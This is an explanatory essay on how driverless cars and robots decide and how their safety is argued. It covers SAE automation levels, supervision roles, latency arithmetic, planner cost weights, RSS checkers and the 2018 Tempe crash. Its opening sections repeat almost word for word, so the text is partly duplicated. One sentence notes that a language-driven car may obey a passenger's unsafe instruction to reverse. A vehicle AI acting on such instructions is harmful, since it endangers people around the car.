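# Autonomous vehicles and robots without human supervision: how they decide and how their safety is argued

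## What is handed over when human supervision is removed?

Autonomous vehicles and robots are machines that sense their surroundings, choose an action and carry it out with motors, brakes or grippers, without a person directing each movement. Driverless taxis are the best known, but the category also includes robot arms in factories and the robots that companies are now building for people's homes. Most of these machines have so far worked under human supervision, meaning that a person watches the machine as it acts and has the duty and the means to step in before it hurts someone. Some companies have now removed that person. Whether they were right to depends on what the person was contributing, which is hard to pin down because supervision includes several jobs.

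### Software that moves things

Engineers call a machine of this sort a cyber-physical system. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, describes such a system as a loop. The system senses its environment, processes the readings, makes a decision and acts on the physical world, and the changed world supplies the next readings. Errors also travel round the loop. A slightly wrong estimate of the car's position leads to a slightly wrong decision and then to a wrong movement of the wheels. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), another survey, counts the environment as part of the loop. That seems right, but it makes the whole loop harder to vouch for, because it includes things nobody designed, such as pedestrians and the weather.

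A braking decision can have physical consequences before anyone can correct it. Text on a screen has no effect until someone acts on it, so a reader can doubt it or its author can delete it first. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, the car needs v²/2a, or about 13.8 metres, to stop. If the software brakes at once, the car stops about six metres short of the pedestrian. If the software first classifies the pedestrian as a shadow and corrects the mistake one second later, the car has already covered 13.9 metres. Even if it brakes hard over the remaining 6.1 metres, it hits the pedestrian at about 37 kilometres per hour.

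A human supervisor has just as little time. Without braking, the car reaches the pedestrian in 1.4 seconds, so a supervisor who waits to see whether the software reacts before moving a foot to the pedal will probably be too late. If designers make the car brake whenever there is doubt, it will sometimes stop hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there, endangering whoever is driving behind. More generally, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory notes in *Physical AI* (2026) that some physical actions have consequences that nobody can reverse.

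How much this matters depends on the machine. Road vehicles are heavy and fast, and they move among strangers who never agreed to take part. A factory robot may be just as forceful, but it usually stays in one place, and the employer decides who comes near it. Household robots tend to be slower and lighter, but they work within reach of children, in rooms their designers have never seen, and around people with no training in supervising robots. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) adopts a definition of an autonomous system that all of these machines can fit, a system "able to take actions with little or no human supervision". The most developed vocabulary for describing how much supervision remains comes from cars.

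### Who does which part of the driving

That vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, which first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. California's regulators still relied on the 2021 revision, SAE International's *J3016*, in 2026. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent edition, which iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* lists as due for revision, so details may change.

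The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving. It consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling the vehicle's intentions with lights, horn or gestures. It does not include choosing the destination or the time of travel. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not meet this definition because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged.

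An SAE level describes how a human and a feature of the car divide the task of driving. At Level 0 the human does all of it. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both. At Level 2 the human still has to watch the road and correct for whatever the feature misses. People often find this hard to believe when they can see the car steering itself. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on NewlyPossible.org, offers this test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

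At Level 3 the ADS performs the entire driving task, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching. That person must still be able to respond when the system issues a request to intervene or when something obvious goes wrong, such as a burst tyre. SAE International calls this being receptive, and gives the example of someone who hears a fire alarm and leaves the building without having monitored the alarm. After issuing a request, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then takes over or brings the car to a stop.

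At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over. If the system fails, or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, the ADS performs what the standard calls the fallback and brings the car to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A person in the driver's seat of a Level 4 car is a passenger and may be asleep. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 relieves the human of watching the road, and the step to Level 4 also relieves them of taking over when the system cannot continue. The second step seems to me to need more justification, because a Level 3 design can still rely on a person for the cases it cannot handle.

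## What is handed over when human supervision is removed?

Autonomous vehicles and robots sense their surroundings, choose an action and carry it out with motors, brakes or grippers, without a person directing each movement. Driverless taxis are the best known, but the category also includes robot arms in factories and the robots that companies are now building for people's homes. Most of these machines have so far worked under human supervision, in which a person watches the machine as it acts and has both the duty and the means to step in before it hurts someone. Some companies have now removed that person. Whether they were right to do so depends on what the person was contributing, which is hard to specify because supervision includes several jobs.

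### Software that moves things

Engineers call such a machine a cyber-physical system. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of 186 studies, describe these systems as a loop in which the system senses its environment, processes the readings, makes a decision and acts on the physical world, which then supplies the next readings. Errors also travel round the loop, so a slightly wrong estimate of the car's position leads to a slightly wrong decision and then to a wrong movement of the wheels. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), another survey, counts the environment itself as part of the loop. That seems right, but it makes the whole loop harder to vouch for, because it includes things nobody designed, such as pedestrians and the weather.

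An error in text can be caught before anyone acts on it, but a braking error can have physical effects that a later correction cannot undo. If a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, a hard stop on a dry road, at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, takes v²/2a, or about 13.8 metres. If the software brakes at once, the car stops about six metres short of the pedestrian. If the software first classifies the pedestrian as a shadow and corrects the mistake one second later, the car has already covered 13.9 metres. It has only 6.1 metres left in which to brake, and it hits the pedestrian at about 37 kilometres per hour.

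The same calculation applies to a human supervisor. Without braking, the car reaches the pedestrian after 1.4 seconds, so a supervisor who waits to see whether the software will react before braking will probably be too late. Designers can't solve this by making the car brake whenever there is doubt, because a hard stop on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there endangers the drivers behind. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory makes the general point in *Physical AI* (2026) that some physical actions have irreversible consequences.

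How much this matters depends on the machine. Road vehicles are heavy and fast, and they move among strangers who never agreed to take part. A factory robot may be just as forceful, but it usually stays in one place, and the employer decides who comes near it. Household robots tend to be slower and lighter, but they work within reach of children, in rooms their designers have never seen, and around people with no training in supervision. All of these machines can fit the definition of an autonomous system adopted in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026): a system "able to take actions with little or no human supervision". The most developed vocabulary for describing how much supervision remains comes from cars.

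### Who does which part of the driving

The vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, which first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. California's regulators still relied on the revision in SAE International's *J3016* (2021) in 2026. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent edition. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* lists that edition as due for revision, so details may change.

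The definitions start from the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle visible to others with lights, horn or signals. It does not include choosing the destination or when to travel. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's job.

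An SAE level describes how a human and a feature of the car divide the task of driving. At Level 0 the human does all of it. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both. The human at Level 2 still has to watch the road and step in when the feature misses something. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation on the website NewlyPossible.org, says "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving", which is a good test because this responsibility is easy to forget when the car is steering itself.

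At Level 3 the automated driving system performs the entire driving task, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching. But that person must remain "receptive", SAE International's term for being able to respond when the system asks them to intervene or when something obvious goes wrong, such as a burst tyre. The standard illustrates the difference between being receptive and monitoring with a fire alarm, which someone can notice without having monitored it. After asking the person to intervene, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds, and the person then takes over or stops the car.

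At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over. If the system fails, or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, the ADS itself performs the response, called the fallback, and brings the car to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. Level 3 already relieves the human of watching, and Level 4 also relieves them of stepping in when the system cannot continue. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is arguably harder to justify than the step from Level 2 to Level 3, because a Level 3 design can still rely on a person for the cases it cannot handle.

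What counts as "minimal" depends on the fault. The car may pull off the road and summon help, or it may stop in its lane. This fallback needs a working ADS. If a total loss of power or computing disables the ADS, the vehicle has only a cruder function, which brings it to a controlled stop wherever it is.

Levels 1 to 4 hold only within an operational design domain, the conditions for which the makers designed the feature. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Level 5 is Level 4 without such limits, so the system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human reasonably could. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* explains that a proof about a model of a machine applies to the real machine only while certain assumptions connecting the two hold. The operational design domain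 matters to any claim about safety because it can be read as a public list of some of those assumptions. With no supervisor aboard, the ADS also has to detect when one of them stops being true.

A manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it intended the feature to do, and no test or set of tests can conclusively verify the assignment. SAE International stresses that the levels are not grades of quality, and its standard imposes no requirements and does not rate performance. The levels do not rank technical difficulty either. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that can handle mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder to build. *Driving Automation Definitions* describes a level, together with its domain, as a promise that the developer makes to the public, which seems right, but someone still has to find out whether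 the developer can keep it.

A prototype robotaxi is already SAE Level 4 if its makers designed it to be, even while a trained driver behind the wheel supervises the whole trip. When the company removes the driver, that supervision ends but the SAE level stays the same.

### The parts of supervision

In the SAE vocabulary, supervising means monitoring a feature's performance, responding when it does something inappropriate and doing whatever else the driving requires. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for automated vehicles, requires much the same of people who supervise test vehicles. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, a test driver must watch the surroundings, the response of the steering and brakes, and the behaviour of the ADS, and must be able to take over immediately.

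A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, judge what it is and whether it matters, and intervene while intervention can still help. Supervision fails if any one of these fails. In the example above, a supervisor who sees the pedestrian and understands the danger, but takes two seconds to reach the brake, is too late to prevent the harm. Someone also has to answer for the outcome, to the injured person and to the authorities. SAE International does not assign this responsibility, since the roles it defines are technical, not legal, and the law differs from place to place. But it is hard to blame a person for failing to watch when their role no longer includes watching, so responsibility tends to pass along with the other three tasks.

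The existing forms of supervision keep different parts. The last column below follows from each person's role and is no statement of the law.

| Form | Notices the fault | Judges it | Intervenes in time | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver: trained, in the driver's seat | Yes | Yes | Yes, with full controls | The driving, alongside the company |
| Monitor in the passenger seat | Yes | Yes | Only with the controls within reach | Use of those controls |
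| Owner supervising a Level 2 car | Yes | Yes | Yes, with full controls | The driving |
| Level 3 user, ready for the fallback | Only alerts and obvious failures | Yes, once alerted | Yes, given several seconds | Responding to the alert |
| Remote assistant | Only what the car reports | Yes | No | The advice |
| Remote driver | Yes, over the link | Yes | Yes, less the delay of the link | The driving, while it lasts |
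| No supervisor | No | No | No | Nothing; the company answers |

The table lists what each role requires, which is not always what people do. SAE International defines roles by what a person is expected to do, so a driver who neglects the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still classed as ready to take over. The safety driver and the Level 2 owner have identical entries in the first three columns. But the safety driver is a trained employee and the owner is a customer, and the table does not show how that difference affects their attention.

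How much a monitor in the passenger seat can do depends on the controls they have. With only a stop button, they can end a bad manoeuvre but not steer out of it, and in fast traffic stopping may be the wrong response. The SAE definitions also treat a person's position in the car as less important than the controls they use. For example, someone in the back seat who supervises automated parking by holding down a button on the key fob, and releases it when a dog runs into the way, counts as a remote driver even though they are inside the vehicle.

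In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle in real time over a radio link. In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself throughout, and a distant person supplies information or advice when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In SAE International's example, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the system to proceed. Both definitions date from the 2021 revision, and an engineer who worked on it, interviewed in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), counted them among its more important changes. BSI (2023), the British standards body, draws the same boundary and expressly excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance.

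A remote assistant therefore still makes some of the judgments but does almost none of the work of detecting problems. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, argues in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that the vehicle retains full responsibility for safe operation, so frequent calls for help add to operating costs but are not a danger. The danger is that a car will fail to call when it should because its software hasn't detected that it is in trouble. In the braking example, the software mistook the pedestrian for a shadow, so nothing would have prompted a call for help.

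The machine already steers and brakes, and a remote person can take on some of the judging, but the hardest part of a safety driver's work to replace is noticing mistakes that the software has not detected. The driver does this with eyes and a brain that do not share the software's faults. Without the driver, the designers must either build error detection into the same machine that makes the errors or show that the undetected ones are rare and mild enough to accept. Hodge and colleagues describe this as a change in the burden of argument. Developers could once rely on a qualified human to deal safely with unusual situations, but now they have to argue that the system will meet its safety requirements by itself throughout its working life. A safety case is the document that sets out this argument and its evidence.

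In late 2026, vehicles with no supervisor aboard carry paying passengers, but only in some cities, as *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026) reported in August. Alphabet's Waymo already ran such a service when it announced in July that it would also drop human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). Other companies are at earlier stages. Amazon's Zoox began driving staff, their families and friends in Los Angeles in November (TrustList, *Zoox robotaxis start driving in Los Angeles, beginning in Santa Monica*). On November 24, Nuro, Uber and Lucid announced tests with an empty driver's seat in the San Francisco Bay Area. They aim to offer public rides in early 2027 (GeekRadar, 2026, *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty*). Nuro is one of six companies permitted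 to test without a driver in California, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026).

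## How does an autonomous car decide what to do?

An autonomous car repeats the loop of sensing, deciding and acting many times a second. To decide, it works out what is around it, estimates what those things will do next, and chooses a path. For more than two decades, most developers wrote separate software for each step, a design that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) calls the modular pipeline. Newer systems merge some or all of the steps into neural networks, but the modular design is the easiest to follow.

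### From the parked van to the brakes

Suppose again that a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour when a pedestrian steps into the road 20 metres ahead, this time from behind a parked van that had hidden them from the sensors. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports that the software of a full-size car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, took 522 milliseconds on average to get from sensor data to a decision.

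The car first senses its surroundings with cameras, which record colour and shape, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which measures speed. The lidar on He and Shi's car completed ten sweeps a second, so it could take up to 100 milliseconds to detect a pedestrian who emerged just after a sweep. The 522 milliseconds do not include that delay. The car took 91 milliseconds to prepare the raw readings and another 31 to work out its own location.

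Detection was the slowest stage, at 281 milliseconds. The software groups the readings into objects, labels them, and follows each one from frame to frame to find its speed, which it can't yet do for a pedestrian who has just appeared. According to *COLA* (2023), a study of such delays, the later stages of Baidu's Apollo driving software do not react to a new object during its first few frames, even when the car has detected it. This presumably prevents some braking for false detections, but it delays the response when someone really has stepped out.

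The software predicts how the pedestrian will move over the next few seconds. They might stop at the edge of the van, keep walking or step back, and the software can assign a probability to each. He and Shi did not time prediction separately. *COLA* found that heavy traffic made prediction take about 1.5 times as long and planning about 1.8 times as long, because there were more objects to consider.

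In Autoware, as *VAP* (2024) describes it, a decision module switches the car from "driving" to "stopping" when it detects a pedestrian close by, and the car then has to plan a path that brings it to a stop. Planning took 119 milliseconds. Control turns the path into steering and braking commands, which takes very little time. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), which tested a faster system, control took less than half a millisecond, compared with 16 milliseconds for perception. *VAP* found control to be the stage most vulnerable to errors, probably because no later stage can correct them.

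At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 7.2 metres in 522 milliseconds. It then needs another 13.8 metres to stop, for a total of 21 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at about 14 kilometres per hour. Passing data between programs took around 369 of the 522 milliseconds. He and Shi estimate that their faster method of sharing data would cut the total to 290 milliseconds, and the car would then stop about two metres short of the pedestrian. But the slowest cycle they recorded took 1.4 seconds, in which the car would almost reach the pedestrian before it starts braking. Commercial cars are probably quicker than this research vehicle, but their slowest cycles matter for the same reason.

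### What the planner is trading off

A planner typically generates many candidate paths, each with a speed for every moment, and gives each path a score called a cost. It throws out the paths that break a fixed limit, such as leaving the road, and takes the cheapest of the rest. A very simple cost function is

J = w_h·H + w_c·C + w_t·T

Here H is the probability of hitting someone, C is the passengers' discomfort, measured as braking in metres per second squared, and T is the delay in seconds. The three w's are weights that the developers choose. Real cost functions also have terms for things like clearance and traffic law, but they work the same way.

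An example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect the car's choice. Before the pedestrian appears, the car can pass the van at 50 kilometres per hour, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting someone, or slow to 30, which reduces the chance to 1 in a million. Slowing requires gentle braking of 1 metre per second squared and adds 3 seconds to the trip. If w_c and w_t are both 1, the weighted total is 4 + w_h/1,000,000 for slowing and w_h/100,000 for keeping speed. Slowing has the lower total only if w_h is above about 444,000, so a car with a weight of 400,000 passes the van at full speed and one with 500,000 slows down. If the developers then double the weight on comfort, the threshold rises to about 556,000 and the second car also keeps its speed, which gives its passengers a smoother ride but puts any pedestrian behind the van at greater risk.

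Setting such numbers by hand is difficult. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company abandoned its modular software partly because "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla now trains a network instead. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step method. The network first learns to imitate good human drivers, including their balance between caution and haste. Developers then refine it by reinforcement learning, which rewards wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions.

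A trained system still has to trade one goal off against another, but the balance now depends on which drivers it learns from and how large the rewards are. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI system, called the Critic, that looks for bad driving, from unsafe or illegal manoeuvres to uncomfortable braking. Somebody still has to decide how much an uncomfortable stop should count compared with a close pass. If that decision is written as a weight in a formula, an investigator at least has a specific number to question.

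### One network or several

After a car with a modular system hits a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the list of detected objects. If so, the mistake came later, perhaps in prediction. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that this design simplifies debugging and lets developers replace one part at a time. But engineers cannot write a rule for every unusual situation in traffic, because the variety is effectively unlimited. A hand-designed list of objects also leaves things out. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that no fixed set of variables is enough to drive well.

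An end-to-end network turns raw sensor data into steering and acceleration commands. Training adjusts every layer to reduce errors in the output, so the network can learn to use cues that no engineer thought to list. However, there may be no place inside the network where anyone can check whether it has detected a pedestrian. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, and that they can train several modules together this way. Engineers can then still examine what some of the modules produce, so the label alone doesn't show how much of a system can be inspected.

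A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and words as input and produces driving movements. Many also produce text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super model outputs a written trace of its reasoning along with each path, which NVIDIA says helps engineers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. Because the trace is another output of the same network, an explanation such as "Slowing for the pedestrian" is evidence about why the car slowed, but it could still be wrong.

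Letting passengers instruct a car in words also creates a hazard that cars without language input don't have. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, give the example of a car that obeys an instruction to reverse without properly checking what is behind it. A car that takes instructions therefore has to recognise dangerous ones and refuse them.

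The larger models are also slow. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public research models on one type of graphics processor. Smaller driving networks needed 63 to 85 milliseconds per plan, while VLAs and video-predicting "world models" needed between 0.49 and 4.1 seconds. The researchers then put five models in a real car, with a safety driver, on a 143-metre route. The two that had scored highest on benchmarks missed a 1.2-second deadline and never reached the end in five trips each. One missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds, so lateness can't be the whole explanation for the failures. A better test of the effect of delay used a model that had finished every trip. It still finished when its plans were delayed by an extra second, but with two extra seconds the safety driver had to take over both times.

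Production cars avoid some of this delay by running smaller models. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car, according to a sponsored Japanese conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). Waymo also trains small models to reproduce what large ones do. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two networks in its cars, a fast one that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and a slower vision-language model. The slower model helps when, for example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear. The fast network is for cases like the parked van, where Dolgov says "milliseconds really matter". A third component uses the output of both networks to produce the car's path.

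Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single camera-based network in 2024, and its driverless Cybercabs now carry paying customers in Austin, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*. The British company Wayve also trains one network for the whole driving task. *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September that Mercedes-Benz had agreed to put Wayve's system in production cars within two years. NVIDIA sells a package that runs a conventional stack and an end-to-end stack side by side. *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that the ride-hailing company Bolt had chosen NVIDIA's software for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe.

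Waymo argues that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety standard at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that Waymo would benefit if regulators agreed, since its newer rivals would then face a higher standard. Understanding AI argues that both sides exaggerate their differences, and cites a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram. That seems plausible, because a company that removes the driver needs some way to catch a bad path, however the path is produced.

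### A simple check on a complicated planner

One design pairs the planner with a second program that checks each path before the car follows it. If the checker is correct and can always substitute a safe action, a mistake by the planner should not cause a crash, however complicated the planner is. Developers can then focus their safety proof on the checker, which is much smaller than the planner.

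Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of rules that a checker can apply. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. They set out to formalise ordinary good driving: keep your distance, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The first of these becomes a minimum following distance:

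d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max), or zero if that is negative

The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

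With both cars at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is two seconds at that speed. Most of the gap comes from the assumption that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car will.

If the gap falls below d, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a until ρ has passed, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this prevents rear-end collisions. The car starts from a safe gap, and every unsafe period ends without a collision, in either a safe gap or a full stop, so the same argument applies to the next period. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed the result for following distances with a theorem prover, a program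 that checks each step of a proof.

The proof applies only to cars that behave as the formula assumes. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the required gap is 45 metres, and a car following at 40 metres may hit it. If a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared instead of 4, it needs a gap of 59 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many reasons braking can differ from what the formula assumes, including ice, downhill slopes, bends, worn or overheated brakes, and a front car with better tyres than expected. Sensors also measure distance and speed with some error.

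Koopman and colleagues also found that the original formula can allow a collision before the cars stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The front car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the rear car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8. The rear car would stop in 35 metres and the front car in 50, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car closes by a metre before it slows to the front car's speed, so it hits the front car if it started less than a metre behind. The original proof excluded this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover it.

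A car that assumed the worst about everything would avoid most of these failures but be of little use. If b_max is infinite, the formula treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the choice as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", so a value that suits one city may be wrong for another.

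More importantly, RSS guarantees only that a car following its rules will not be to blame for a crash, as RSS defines blame, not that nobody will get hit. For example, it lets a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly cut into its path. The car must respond once the pedestrian is visible, but by then it may be too late, and under RSS the car would not be responsible. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle.

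A checker also needs data showing that the pedestrian is there. If it relies on the planner's list of objects, and the software has classified the pedestrian as a shadow, it will approve a path through them. Separate sensing for the checker helps but requires more hardware. Waymo's checker tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, but Waymo says it is also AI-based. That may let it handle more situations than a formula can, but it loses some of the simplicity that made a checker attractive, and the safety case then has to cover a second learned component. In NVIDIA's version, the conventional and end-to-end stacks each propose a path, and an arbitration layer picks one.

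### When a part breaks

The planner and checker can't stop the car if the brakes don't respond. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate functional safety, which concerns broken hardware and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns bad decisions by a system that is working as built. In an ordinary car, the driver can usually still brake or steer when the power assistance fails. A driverless car needs a backup for every function required to stop.

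Waymo's safety report *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017) described a backup computer that runs all the time, a second braking system, a second steering motor with its own controller, and independent power supplies. The separate power matters most, because two braking systems that share a battery can fail together. If each of two braking systems fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If 1 per cent of failures affect both systems, through a shared connector or the same bug, both will fail a thousand times as often, about once in 10 million hours.

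The car also has to notice the fault. A common method is a heartbeat, a signal that each program sends at regular intervals, so that a missing signal shows the program has crashed. The data-sharing software built by He and Shi includes a heartbeat, along with timestamps that show when sensor data is too old to use. The car's response depends on what still works. A car that has lost one camera may be able to drive slowly to a parking place. If the main computer fails, the backup has to stop the car by itself. In one common design, it follows a stopping path that the main computer updated every cycle while it was working. The car brakes to a halt, turns on its hazard lights, holds itself in place and calls for help.

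### The trolley problem and ordinary driving

The best-known ethical question about autonomous cars is whom they should hit if they cannot avoid hitting someone. Philosophers call such dilemmas trolley problems, after a thought experiment about a runaway tram. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) used an online game to put versions of these dilemmas to people and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength by region, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

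The study measured what people choose in a game where they know exactly who will die. A real car has a fraction of a second to act on uncertain detections, and if it has enough control to choose a victim, it can usually brake as well. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view of it, deserve more attention. Cars face these situations constantly, and a company's software handles them the same way across its whole fleet. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a related point about RSS, whose line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

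The example of the parked van supports the critics. At 50 kilometres per hour, with He and Shi's average delay, the car hits the pedestrian. At 40, it travels 5.8 metres while deciding and 8.8 while braking, and stops more than five metres short of the pedestrian. The planner determined the outcome when it chose a speed for passing the van, before anyone was in the road.

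## Does a human supervisor make an automated vehicle safer?

An attentive person behind the wheel might have slowed for the parked van before anyone stepped out from behind it, whatever speed the planner had chosen. The main reason to keep a supervisor is that software copes with the situations its developers or training data covered, while a person can often recognise trouble outside them. Test programmes rely on this ability, because companies test cars on public roads partly to find out what the software gets wrong. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few of engineers' safety measures would work without the variability of human behaviour, which engineers tend to treat as a fault to remove.

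The main objection to human supervision is that people are bad at watching machines that nearly always work. The best-documented example, a fatal crash in 2018, also provides some of the best evidence for supervision.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cabin video. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

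| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down at the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", still outside the path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
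| 1.2 | "Bicycle", in the car's path; an emergency, but holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres per hour. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane like a car.

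Uber had programmed the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, braking within the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared could no longer prevent the crash, and the system was designed to slow the car only gently in that case. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at that limit as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to under 30 kilometres per hour.

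The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radar would interfere, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British track test with the same model of car also ended in a miss or a much slower impact.

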